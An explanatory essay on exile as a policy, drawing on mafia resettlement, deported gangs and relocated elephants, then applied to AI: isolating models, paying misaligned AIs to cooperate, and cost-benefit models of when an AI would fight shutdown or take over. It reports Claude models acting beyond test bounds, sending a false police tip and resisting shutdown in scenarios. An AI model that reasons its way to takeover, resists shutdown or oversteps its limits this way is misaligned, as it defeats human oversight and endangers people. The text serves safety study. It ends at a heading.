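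The racket soon spread into politics. About a third of Bardonecchia's voters were Calabrians who worked in construction, and Lo Presti controlled their votes. The mayor said the town should be grateful that the resettlement policy had brought it Lo Presti and Mazzaferro. In 1995 Italy's president dissolved the town council because of mafia influence, the first time this had happened in northern or central Italy. The following year, the political group that had supported the disgraced mayor won almost 70% of the vote.

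A court sent Mazzaferro away from Calabria, and he settled in Bardonecchia in 1972. Varese says that Lo Presti also came because of forced resettlement, but dates his arrival to 1952, four years before the law. So Lo Presti, who founded the best-known mafia outpost in the north, may not have come because of the law.

The province of Verona received about 100 people under the policy between 1965 and 1974. That was nearly twice as many as the courts sent to the province of Turin, which includes Bardonecchia, between 1961 and 1972. Several of those sent to Verona belonged to 'Ndrangheta families. In the early 1970s the Calabrians began demanding money from businesses and offered furniture makers protection against a wave of lorry thefts. They kidnapped ten residents for ransom and tried to take over the drug trade, but by 1983 they had failed and left.

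Varese argues that Verona had little use for the Calabrians' services. Its furniture makers exported to northern Europe and the United States, so driving out a local competitor would have gained them almost nothing. Its drug dealers knew their customers and punished cheats by refusing to trade with them again. Most newcomers to the city came from the surrounding countryside and found legal jobs. Residents also campaigned against the Calabrians, and officials who had taken their bribes lost their posts.

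Yet resettlement harmed Verona for about a decade. It also failed to separate the Calabrians from their associates, since the group relied on hiding places in Calabria for its kidnappings and returned to crime there after leaving Verona.

Two towns are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Verona was far larger, with few southern migrants and a different economy, and any of these might have been enough to keep a mafia out. But Varese also reports that the provinces of Cuneo, Asti and Alessandria, near Turin, received 63, 36 and 54 resettled people without a mafia taking root. Those cases make it hard to argue that the arrival of mafiosi was enough by itself. His claim that Milan escaped despite heavy migration from the south now looks weaker, because Calamunci and Frattini describe several mafia groups operating around the city.

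### How the Italian findings fit together

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Buonanno and Pazzona | Northern provinces with different numbers of migrants and resettled mafiosi | Resettlement and migration together helped mafias spread |
| Scognamiglio | Changes in 75 provinces that received more or fewer mafiosi | No conclusive effect on crime, but more construction jobs |
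| Varese | Bardonecchia and Verona | A mafia took root only where people wanted its protection |
| Calamunci and Frattini | Towns that did and did not receive mafiosi, before and after | A lasting fall in payment of the television licence fee |

These findings are more compatible than they look. A mafia that controls the building trade in one town may barely change the crime total for a whole province, especially if it avoids attracting the police. The harm also seems to have been concentrated in certain places. Suppose each resettled mafioso causes ten extra crimes a year in provinces with many migrants working illegally, and none elsewhere. If one province in ten has many such migrants and every province receives the same number of mafiosi, the average effect is one crime per mafioso, which is easy to miss in noisy data. A study that tests for the combined effect of mafiosi and migrants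 is more likely to detect the harm.

It probably also mattered who was moved. Caglayan, Flamini and Jahanshahi find that resettling high-ranking bosses significantly helped mafias establish themselves in the north. A simple count of resettled people gives a boss the same weight as a minor suspect, and some of those sent north may have had little to do with a mafia. In February 1974, 16 people were living in Verona under the policy, and only four of them had been convicted of mafia crimes.

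All four studies leave out what happened in the south. If resettlement seriously weakened the clans at home, it might have done more good there than harm in the north. That seems unlikely in Calabria, where the government dissolved 18 councils in the 1990s because of the 'Ndrangheta's influence on elections. But the clans might have been even stronger if their bosses had stayed.

The test for whether an exile stays away also misses much of this harm, because it covers only attacks on the people who sent him away. Under that test, exiling a mafioso would count as a success even if he took over an Alpine town, as long as he never went home.

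### Sicilian mafiosi in the United States

Thirty years before the resettlement law, Mussolini's government used force against the Sicilian mafia. On 1 January 1926 Cesare Mori, the official in charge, surrounded the town of Gangi with about 800 men, cut its telephone lines and had every house searched. His forces raided another 28 towns over the following months. They killed or arrested many mafiosi, and others fled. A US presidential commission later estimated that at least 500 members reached the United States in the 1920s. The crackdown displaced them, although no policy sent them there.

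In *The Departed*, Anelli, Pinotti and Porreca (2025) traced the effects in eleven big-city areas, which they divided into equal hexagons about the size of a modern census tract. Because new migrants tend to settle near people from their home town, the researchers compared neighbourhoods where people from the 29 raided towns already lived in 1920 with neighbourhoods settled by other Sicilians.

Of the mafia leaders active in 1959 who could be found in the 1920 census, 63% had lived in neighbourhoods linked to the raided towns. Random samples of Sicilian neighbourhoods contained 11% of these leaders on average. The linked neighbourhoods also contained 50% of the businesses with mafia connections, compared with 15% for the random samples.

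These leaders were already in America six years before the raids, so they can't be the mafiosi who fled from Mori. Anelli and colleagues argue that the fugitives brought criminal experience and drew in Sicilians who already lived nearby. Joe Magliocco, for example, arrived in 1914 at fifteen and was working as a building labourer in Brooklyn in 1920. He first appears in criminal records in late 1928, and became deputy to his brother-in-law Joe Profaci, one of the mafiosi who had fled Sicily.

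But Mori chose to raid towns where the mafia was strong, and earlier migrants from those towns could have brought mafia connections with them. Their neighbourhoods might then have produced mafia leaders even without the raids.

Only Chicago has murder records detailed enough to show when things changed. After 1926, the murder rate in neighbourhoods linked to the raided towns rose by 20–25% more than in comparable areas, or about one extra murder a year for every 100,000 people. A simpler comparison gives a slightly smaller estimate that is barely statistically significant. Murders also rose in adjacent neighbourhoods. The violence may have spread, or Prohibition-era gang wars may have hit that part of Chicago for other reasons.

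In the other cities, where Anelli and colleagues had to use imprisonment as their measure, the imprisonment rate in the affected neighbourhoods rose by more than 6 per 10,000 residents between 1930 and 1940, from about 3. Federal surveyors in the late 1930s were also about 40% more likely to give these neighbourhoods the lowest grade for mortgage lending.

In 2016, median household income in the same neighbourhoods was about $8,800 higher than elsewhere in the same cities, after allowing for Italian and Sicilian settlement, and more of the people who grew up there had finished college. Anelli and colleagues suggest that mafiosi invested their profits locally and provided credit that banks refused. They may have, but much else happened to American inner cities in ninety years. The murder figures are better evidence about displacement because they follow the raids closely.

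Mussolini announced in 1927 that the mafia was finished. An FBI article sixty years later said that its roots had survived and that senior members had either joined the Fascist Party or emigrated. Despite the distance, the Sicilian and American groups stayed close until at least 1950 and may have influenced each other's choice of leaders.

### Gang members sent to El Salvador

Many young Salvadoran refugees in Los Angeles joined street gangs or formed their own, including MS-13. They gained criminal skills and contacts as they moved in and out of American prisons. A 1996 US law greatly increased the deportation of people with criminal records, and thousands of gang members went back to El Salvador between then and 2012.

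Sviatschi (2022), in *Spreading Gangs*, finds that these deportations raised homicide rates and gang activity in El Salvador and led gangs to recruit more children. The estimates use differences in deportations over time and between age groups, along with the locations of US gangs within El Salvador. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, gang-related crimes such as extortion and drug offences grew significantly, while other crimes did not change. That supports Sviatschi's explanation, because a general breakdown of order after the country's civil war should have increased other crimes too.

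El Salvador was already violent before the law. In 1995, the year before it, the country had 139 homicides per 100,000 people, according to Working Immigrants' *The MS-13 gang, born in Los Angeles, deported to El Salvador* (2024). The US rate was about 10 even at its peak in 1980. Deportation added organised gangs to a country already struggling to control violence, whereas Verona had plenty of jobs and little violent crime when the Calabrians arrived.

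The gangs also limited opportunities for people who never joined them. *Gangs, labor mobility and development* (Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi, 2025) compares Salvadorans living on either side of gang borders. Those inside gang territory had lower incomes and less education than people 50 metres away, and these gaps did not exist before the gangs arrived. One reason is that gangs restrict where residents can go, which limits the jobs they can take. *US Criminal Deportations and Human Capital in Central America* (Sviatschi, 2019) also finds that people exposed to gang leaders as children got less schooling than those who were already over 16 when the law passed.

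Other countries may have suffered similar effects. A study of up to 123 countries between 2003 and 2014, summarised by PoliSciData, found that deporting convicts from the United States increased homicide in the countries that received them. Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for much of the effect.

Some of the harm came back to the United States. Sviatschi finds that the deportations also increased the migration of Salvadoran children, which could lead to more deportations. In surveys by Médecins Sans Frontières reported in 2018, almost 40% of migrants from El Salvador, Honduras and Guatemala said they left partly because of attacks or threats against themselves or their families. Deported gang members were only one source of that violence, but the United States had sent them to a country whose people had strong reasons to move north, so it could not expect all the consequences to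 stay there.

### Bin Laden leaves Sudan

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, lived in Sudan until May 1996, when the government asked him to leave and he flew to Afghanistan. The United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had all pressed Sudan to stop sheltering militants, and the UN had just imposed sanctions. Saudi Arabia had stripped him of his citizenship and did not want him back, and American prosecutors had not yet charged him.

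While Osama bin Laden lived in Sudan, its government could lose trade and diplomatic ties by protecting him, and foreign intelligence services could watch him in Khartoum. The Taliban, who captured Kabul four months after he moved to Afghanistan, had far less to lose and controlled territory that outsiders could hardly reach. US intelligence later estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps he supported there before September 2001.

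Al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, killing 224 people, and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. Its members had begun scouting the embassy in Nairobi while bin Laden was still in Sudan, so the first attack might have happened even if he had stayed. He had also lost much of his money by the time he left, and the move probably weakened him for a while. But it took him from a host that foreign governments could pressure to one that let him rebuild, and nobody had arranged to have him watched there.

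### Elephants that would not stay away

Governments can try to influence a dictator or gang leader with offers and threats, but these don't work on elephants. In Sri Lanka, wildlife officers often capture male elephants that raid crops or break into houses, and release them in national parks. In *Problem-Elephant Translocation*, Fernando, Leimgruber and colleagues (2012) fitted GPS collars to 12 of these elephants, which officers moved 16 times in total, an average of 135 kilometres per move. For comparison, they tracked 12 males that stayed in their home areas, ten of which had also caused trouble.

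| Response | Elephants | Moves | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homers | 3 | 5 | Returned to the capture site three times, and headed towards it twice more |
| Wanderers | 5 | 6 | Travelled widely, but without finding their way back |
| Settlers | 4 | 5 | Established a new range near the release site |

One relocated elephant travelled 48 kilometres back to where it was caught in five days. Another, called Brigadier, wandered to the coast and swam out to sea. Navy divers found him five kilometres offshore and brought him back. He settled in a new area, where he kept causing trouble, and died after falling into a well.

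The parks had plenty of water, wild food and female elephants, and Fernando and colleagues saw no sign that resident males drove the newcomers out. Yet after 14 of the 16 moves the elephant left the park, and in the other two someone shot it before it could leave. Fernando and colleagues think most were trying to get home, since a familiar range is valuable to an animal that has spent years learning it. If so, even a well-stocked park could not replace home for them. The distance an elephant was moved did not predict whether it would return, wander or settle.

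Moving elephants seldom worked, even when they settled in their new area. Most of the moved elephants raided crops again, and four of the 12 entered major towns, which none of the resident elephants did. Every elephant that reached an electric fence at a park boundary eventually broke through, although the fences may have been poor. Two elephants did not raid after their release, but officers may have caught the wrong animals, since most raids happen at night and the raider can be far away by the time a capture team arrives.

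The 12 moved elephants killed five people, while the 12 resident elephants killed nobody. The researchers tracked both groups for similar lengths of time. If moving made no difference and each death were independent, the moved elephants would cause all five deaths about one time in 25. They may have been more dangerous to begin with, because officers usually move elephants after a serious incident. But moving them probably added to the danger, because they didn't know the new landscape and ran into people they would have known how to avoid at home.

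Removal also harmed the elephants. Five of the 12 died, a rate of 0.44 deaths per elephant per year of tracking, compared with 0.10 among resident elephants. All had survived to adulthood in their original ranges.

A later study in Malaysia tracked 48 elephants and also found that moving them does not really work, because they find their way to nearby settlements (Free Malaysia Today's *Moving elephants elsewhere doesn’t resolve conflicts, say researchers* (2021)). Fernando and colleagues say officials keep moving elephants because of public and political pressure, and grant that a capture can calm people after a death. Mongabay's *You can move an elephant to the jungle* (2021) recommends protecting habitat, building fences and trenches, and paying farmers for damage. These measures leave the elephants in place, so they depend on the patience of nearby residents.

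## Can an isolated computer system serve as a place of exile for an AI?

An AI system is software, so unlike an elephant, it can be in many places at once. Thousands of copies can run at the same time, and moving one does not remove the system if the others stay behind. Even when there is only one copy, moving it means copying its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to another computer and then deleting the originals.

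Exiling an AI to an isolated computer removes it completely only if people delete every copy elsewhere, which quickly gets harder as the number of copies grows. If they have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest, they will find all of 100 copies only about 37% of the time. Deleting every copy is impossible for some models whose weights are public. Chinese satellites have run the Qwen3 model in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, but its developer, Alibaba, has published the weights, and anyone who downloaded them can still run it on Earth. Developers who keep their weights private try to prevent theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced security measures that "make it harder to steal model weights", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*. Such measures reduce the number of stray copies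 but can't guarantee that there are none.

Copies also make an exiled AI harder to deter. Napoleon risked his island and his life when he sailed from Elba. An AI risks much less by attacking if it has copies elsewhere that share the aims it cares about.

An AI depends on others for supplies more than most human exiles do. A freed convict in New South Wales could grow his own food, but an AI needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs. For now, people provide all of these, so they can stop an isolated system by cutting its power. Because of this dependence, such a system is not a separate resource domain, just as St Helena was not one for Napoleon.

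### What permeability means

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how an AI system can be partly cut off. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, for example by paying for data or computing time. The economy's permeability, or how much crosses its boundary in either direction, can vary widely.

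At one extreme, AI agents take part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead there without anyone having planned it. At the other extreme, agents are kept in a sandbox that nothing enters or leaves. The researchers reject that option because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", as agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to do anything for them.

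They are more interested in the range between. They worry partly that a crisis among AI agents could spread too fast for people to react, as probably happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest giving AI agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money. A daily cap on exchange, for instance, could limit how much of a crash reached people before they stepped in. They also suggest that in high-risk sectors, agents may have to pass tests in a sealed sandbox before leaving it.

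No single company or government controls how permeable the whole system is. If one company isolates its agents and its rivals don't, its customers may switch to a rival. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect isolation to require coordination, which is hard to achieve.

Exiling an AI requires stronger isolation than the sandbox economy does, because the sandbox economy's safeguards mostly address accidents and instability. A currency barrier could slow an unintended market panic, but a misaligned AI might look for ways around it.

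### Cutting the links of a research service

Tomašev and colleagues include scientific research among their examples of work for AI agents. They point out that experiments use materials and energy, sometimes need human volunteers, and often depend on tools or data that belong to someone else. Imagine a company whose AI designs new battery materials. The AI starts with full internet access and a budget, and the company then cuts the AI's links one at a time.

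| Links that remain | What people lose | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access, a budget and direct orders to laboratories | Nothing | The AI can buy things, contact anyone and perhaps copy itself elsewhere |
| Internet access, but people do the buying and ordering | Speed, since each experiment waits for approval | It can still affect websites and the people it deals with |
| A fixed library of data, with people running experiments and reporting results | New papers and other companies' tools | It can mislead the people who approve its experiments |
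| The library and written designs, with no results coming back | Learning from failure, so more of the designs are bad | A design may have a flaw or a dangerous use that reviewers miss |
| Yes-or-no answers to people's questions | Nearly all of the design work | It can steer people's decisions through its answers |
| None | The whole service | The isolation may fail through a mistake, or because someone ends it |

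Even a narrow communication link can give an isolated AI a lot of influence. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of 1,048,576 (2²⁰). If a company uses twenty of the AI's answers to choose among a million candidate materials, the AI controls the choice as fully as if it had named the material. The company benefits from the answers only by acting on them, so it can't benefit without letting the AI influence what it does.

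But the benefit and the risk needn't fall at the same rate. Taking away the AI's budget slows the company somewhat but removes several of the worst dangers. Usefulness also depends on whether people can check the results. An AI that proves theorems needs no laboratory, and a separate program can check its proofs, so it could stay useful with very few links. Political advice would be hard to check even if a reviewer read every word. The claim that a sealed system is useless is strictly true only of the last row of the table, and the arrangements just above it may be good enough for some kinds of work.

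If people only want to be rid of the AI, it doesn't matter that the AI is useless to them in isolation. Britain likewise gained only Napoleon's absence by exiling him to St Helena. However, someone has to keep paying for the electricity to run a system that gives them nothing in return.

### Anthropic cuts off its evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, but in October 2026 it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

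As the title of that article suggests, one model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. It sent the tip through the link on 18 July, and Anthropic did not find out until 28 September, ten weeks later. The tip did little harm because the police system had marked it as spam. A month before the suspension, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described a more basic problem, in which test environments that were supposed to have no internet access had it because of a configuration error. One of the resulting incidents dated from January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, which shows that people can be wrong for months about whether a system is isolated.

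With tests no longer using real websites, Anthropic may learn less about how models behave on them. That drawback seems reasonable for a temporary measure. But the company cut the link where doing so was least disruptive, in its own tests, while customers kept using other copies of Claude. The suspension made a testing environment more isolated but did not remove Claude from anywhere.

### Confinement or a place the AI would choose?

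An isolated computer could be a prison or a home, depending on what the AI wants. In the test for whether an exile stays away, isolation lowers p, the AI's chance of a successful attack, and giving the AI a place it likes lowers V, what it would gain from attacking. An AI that wants to explore mathematics might have most of what it wants inside, but one that wants to run a country would have almost nothing it wants there, however fast the computer is.

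Even the mathematical AI might not be content for long. If it had one of Mohseni's insatiable goals, such as proving as many theorems as possible, it would want every computer on Earth. It would settle willingly in a limited system only if its goals were achievable inside that system and fairly easy to satisfy.

People would also struggle to tell whether the AI was settled or merely locked in, because a quiet AI looks the same in both cases. They could learn more by opening a link to the outside, but that would create the risk the isolation was meant to prevent. Sri Lanka's relocated elephants had plenty of food and water in their parks, and officials learned only when the elephants left that this was not enough.

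An AI would also have reason to worry about its supplies. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes small closed worlds, each with six AI agents that spent "energy" to keep running. In one, the agents could talk, vote and give each other energy, but had no work to do. All six stopped running with energy still in their accounts, because they had used up a separate quota of calls to the AI model that powered them. In 24 other worlds, agents could earn energy, but only by completing tasks that the researchers supplied, three a day. The experiment was about how economic behaviour emerges and provides little evidence of what an AI would choose, but it illustrates how wealth inside an isolated system can be worthless if somebody outside controls the hardware.

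### Computing time as compensation

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes offering an isolated system as a reward to an AI that admits it is misaligned, meaning that it wants to disempower people or help other AIs do so. People would quickly give the AI something it wants. They might spend money on a cause it cares about or give it computing time in a secure environment. At a minimum, they would offer it an "easy retirement", running it at slow speed in such an environment. The reward must not pose any risk, so the AI would not get free control of resources it could use in a takeover.

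Under the proposal, AIs that cooperated when they could have helped a takeover would also receive a much larger payment later, once people have solved alignment and are rich enough to afford it easily. Immediate rewards should appeal to AIs with short-term goals, and later ones to AIs with long-term goals.

Training alone can't replace these offers. If developers rewarded a model during training for admitting misalignment, it would learn to say it was misaligned whether or not it was. And they can't train a model not to betray them if they would notice the betrayal only when it was too late.

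The proposal gives a condition for when the later payment works. Let T be the value of a takeover to the AI and U the value of the compensation, with zero for getting neither. Let w be the chance that people keep control even if the AI works against them, and d the chance that its working against them makes them lose. The AI does better by cooperating if

wU > d(T − U), which is the same as U > dT / (w + d).

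Suppose a takeover is worth 100. For a fairly weak AI, w might be 0.6 and d only 0.05, so any compensation worth more than about 8 is enough. For a powerful one, w might be 0.3 and d 0.5, so the compensation must be worth more than 62.5. A slow computer in a locked room might be worth 8 to an AI, but is unlikely to be worth 62.5 unless the AI is very easily satisfied. This kind of retirement is therefore most likely to appeal to AIs that could do little harm by refusing it. The proposal acknowledges much of this. It is aimed mainly at AIs of roughly human ability that could not take over by themselves, and it includes a guess that the idea is perhaps 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment.

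An AI that accepts retirement also has to trust the people running the computer. Louis XVIII only withheld Napoleon's pension, but a company could pause a retired AI for a decade without the AI noticing. Sealing the system makes this worse, since the AI can't check whether people have kept their other promises, such as a donation to its favourite cause. The proposal suggests written commitments, a dedicated fund and a record of keeping promises to earlier AIs. These would help, but they all depend on people who will have less reason to keep their word once the AI has given up its secrets. Charles Taylor at least had a host who was separate from his enemies. An independent trust or a foreign government might play a similar role for an AI by running the computer, but outsiders could likewise press it to break its word.

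### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic made a smaller promise that is easier to keep. It committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was safety. Some Claude models had argued or acted against being shut down and replaced in fictional test scenarios, and a model that expects to be preserved may have less reason to resist.

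Saved weights do nothing until someone runs them, so a stored model isn't in exile; it has no resources and pursues no aims. An AI that wants to achieve something in the world loses almost as much from being stored as from being deleted, so a promise to preserve its weights would do little to persuade it to cooperate.

Preservation is still useful as a first step. People can't later reward an AI for cooperating now if they have deleted it, and storing weights costs very little compared with running them. But someone could steal a stored copy, so a company that wants to remove a dangerous AI for good would have to guard its archive as carefully as its working computers.

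### Data centres in orbit

Several companies now want to put computers in space, where sunlight is plentiful. That sunlight is also part of the argument that space would ease competition for resources. On 25 November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Less than a week later, the chip company Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for these satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. Nvidia adapted the platform from its Vera Rubin platform and worked with SpaceX on the design, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

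The hardware in orbit is far more modest. The table combines Introl's February 2026 survey, *The Orbital Data Center Race*, with plans reported by Axios (*How data centers in space could become a reality*, 2026) and Quartz (2026).

| Owner | In orbit in February 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | No data-centre satellites | A test by 2028, and up to a million satellites |
| Google | None | Two prototypes, built by Planet Labs, by about early 2027 |
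| Starcloud | One satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip | 88,000 satellites |
| Kepler Communications | Ten satellites | Hundreds of satellites |
| Axiom Space | Two computing nodes | A node on the International Space Station in 2027 |

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which ran Qwen3, has 12 working satellites. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). Google has since booked a launch for its satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects space to become a more normal place for data centres in "a decade or so".

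None of these systems would isolate an AI. Their owners are building them to serve customers on Earth, so they need fast links to the ground and to each other. A radio signal reaches a satellite 600 kilometres overhead in about two milliseconds. Axiom's nodes use laser links to other satellites that carry 2.5 gigabits per second, according to Space Odyssey Hub. At that speed, a model with a terabyte of weights could reach another satellite in under an hour.

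If a data centre on the ground stops obeying commands, a technician can go in and disconnect it, but nobody can easily do that in orbit. Boulding's gradient would work against the people who exiled the AI, because the AI could reach them by radio far more easily than they could reach its hardware. They would still have some control, since the owner can send a shutdown command and stop launching replacements.

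Those replacements are the main reason an AI in orbit could not yet operate independently. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects SpaceX to build a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of the chips. Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned the regulator in the case, but the launch shortfall is large regardless of who reports it. SpaceX says its goal requires thousands of launches a year, while the authorities have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket it plans to use. Starship has reached orbit twice. The licence sets no deadline before 2033.

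If SpaceX built a million satellites and each lasted five years, it would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep the fleet the same size. At 145 launches a year, each rocket would have to carry almost 1,400 satellites. An AI in such a fleet would have solar power, but its chips and spare parts would still come from factories on Earth, and people would decide whether to launch the rockets carrying them.

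## Would a powerful AI go to space and leave people alone?

If an AI in orbit could one day build its own chips and spare parts, it would have its own source of resources, far richer than Earth. Some writers think it would then have little reason to fight people, or even to stay near them.

### The case for a peaceful departure

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has predicted for years that AIs will leave for space. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told a summit that AIs would realise that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere" but in space. Axios quotes him as saying that they will "march out to where the resources are". In Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he expects trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, with AI spreading through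 the galaxy over the next few million years.

Schmidhuber does not promise that these AIs will leave Earth as it is. In the 2017 speech he said that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light while the rest escapes, and added, "It's not going to stay like that." AIs that set out to capture the rest could easily block Earth's share too.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is also not very afraid that superintelligence will destroy humanity, he says in *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025). He argues, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself perfectly content and would then have no use for endless water, energy or land. He suggests giving fairly smart AIs this ability, so that one could turn itself into a "harmless stoner". As a partial precedent, he notes that people in rich societies have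 shifted their spending from goods to services.

However, an AI would judge such a change by the goals it already has. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would have reason to refuse to make itself content with a hundred, because it would then prove fewer. Smith's idea works better for an AI that wants to feel satisfied than for one that wants to achieve something in the world.

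Smith also proposes developing space faster, so that AIs and people compete less over scarce resources. Space is hostile to people but much less so to robots and computers. This proposal doesn't require AIs to be content, because even a very ambitious AI might find it easier to expand in space than to fight for land on Earth.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc with the same radius, R. By the time the light has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

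πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Schmidhuber mentions this tiny share to show how much there is elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, argues that it gives us little reason to expect an AI to spare Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. He can afford to, but that is very little evidence that he wants to.

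But the comparison also suggests that a weak reason to spare Earth might be enough, since people often spend $77 on things they care about only slightly.

### When an AI would fight to avoid being shut down

An AI may also fight people because it fears them, whether or not it wants their resources. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this, and Potapov's case for an exit from Earth builds on that model.

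In the model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it keeps running. People shut it down with probability s per period, after which it earns nothing. Alternatively, it can take over. That costs it C once, along with the current period's reward, but afterwards nobody can shut it down. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, its two options are worth

cooperating: 1 / (1 − δ(1 − s))

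taking over: δ / (1 − δ) − C.

Saklakov's main example sets δ at 0.99 and s at 0.01. Cooperating is then worth about 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the AI takes over if the cost C is below 48.75. Without any risk of shutdown, cooperating would be worth 100, so a 1% risk per period roughly halves its value. A less patient AI, with δ at 0.9, would take over only if the cost were below about 3.7, even with a 10% risk of shutdown per period.

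If the AI would gain or break even by fighting, people who know this are better off shutting it down first, so Saklakov finds no stable peace. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace is possible as long as people can tell that it would lose. Saklakov warns that calculating a complex AI's incentives may be impractical even for someone who knows exactly how the AI works.

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to seize control. The formulas support a weaker claim, because a misaligned AI still cooperates if it would lose enough by fighting or if it cares little about the future. The model also assumes that every takeover succeeds, which overstates the appeal of fighting for an AI that might fail.

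In Saklakov's model, the AI earns the same reward per period before and after a takeover, so it gains nothing from Earth's land, energy or metal. It fights only to avoid being shut down, so if s were zero it would never fight, however little it would lose by fighting.

### How an exit changes the calculation

Potapov argues that a credible route off Earth gives the AI another way to escape that fear. It can cooperate with people while it depends on their industry, use the proceeds to build its own industry in space, and gradually move out of their reach. Mars is the main example, because it has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, many useful metals and probably nuclear fuel. The AI would import precision parts from Earth at first, then make more and more of them itself.

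Potapov expects this to change every term in Saklakov's model. The risk of shutdown would fall as the AI moved its computers and power supply off Earth. Fighting early on would do the AI serious harm, because a war would cut off parts it can't yet make. The AI would gain more from cooperating than in the basic model, because cooperation would give it access to factories and capital. Saklakov's model gives patient AIs the strongest incentive to take over, but a war that ruined their chance to leave would also hurt them the most.

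Potapov makes this argument without numbers, but an exit can be added to Saklakov's example. Suppose each period is a year and the AI faces a 1% annual risk of shutdown until it leaves after N years, and none afterwards. Cooperating is then worth 50.25 + 49.75 × 0.9801ᴺ. Suppose also that a takeover can fail, leaving the AI with nothing.

| Years until the AI can leave | Chance that it is still running by then | It fights if a certain takeover costs less than | It fights if a free takeover has a chance of success above |
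|---|---|---|---|
| Never able to leave | n/a | 48.75 | 51% |
| 100 | 37% | 42.1 | 57% |
| 50 | 61% | 30.5 | 69% |
| 20 | 82% | 15.5 | 84% |

An exit within 20 years makes the AI much less willing to fight, but an exit a century away makes little difference. Potapov thinks a self-sufficient machine industry on Mars is nearly achievable in several decades to a century, which covers most of the range between 20 years and a century. Advanced AI might speed up the work, and an earlier exit would do more to keep the peace.

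Potapov's point about patience also holds. If δ rises to 0.999, an AI with no exit would attempt a free takeover even if its chance of success were only 9%, because it values the distant future and expects people to shut it down long before then. With an exit in 20 years, it would need a chance of about 82%.

These results depend on people staying calm while the AI prepares to leave. If the plan frightened them into raising the annual risk of shutdown to 5% during a 20-year build-up, the AI would be willing to give up almost 58 for a takeover that was sure to succeed. That is more than it would give up if it had no way to leave and the annual risk were still 1%, so announcing a departure could make war more likely.

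### An AI could probably replace people on Earth first

An AI that needs human-made chips can't leave for good, and it would lose its supply if it destroyed the people who make them. Potapov relies on this dependence to keep the early years peaceful.

Machines that can run mines, power stations and chip factories on Mars could probably run them on Earth sooner. The factories already exist here, spare parts are close by, and nobody has to launch anything. The AI would therefore go through a period when it no longer needed people but had not yet escaped their control.

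The AI's losses from a war could fall sharply in that period. Suppose that at the start of a 20-year build-up, the AI would lose supplies worth 40 in a war. This is well above 15.5, so it cooperates. Ten years later, with ten years left, it would fight only if it would lose less than about 8. If its machines can now replace most human suppliers and it would lose only 5, it fights. People who foresee this have a reason to stop the project in its early years, when the AI is least able to resist.

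Potapov suggests tying the AI's access to critical supplies to limits on its behaviour at each stage. For example, people could keep control of the most advanced chip factories until the AI had moved most of its other operations off Earth. The AI would then have a lot to lose from fighting for a longer period, but it would also have to wait longer for independence, which makes fighting more attractive. The plan would work only if losing the chips mattered more to the AI than waiting the extra years.

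Once an AI no longer needs or fears people, how it treats them depends on its goals. Potapov does not claim that the exit makes it benevolent.

### Why it might take Earth as well

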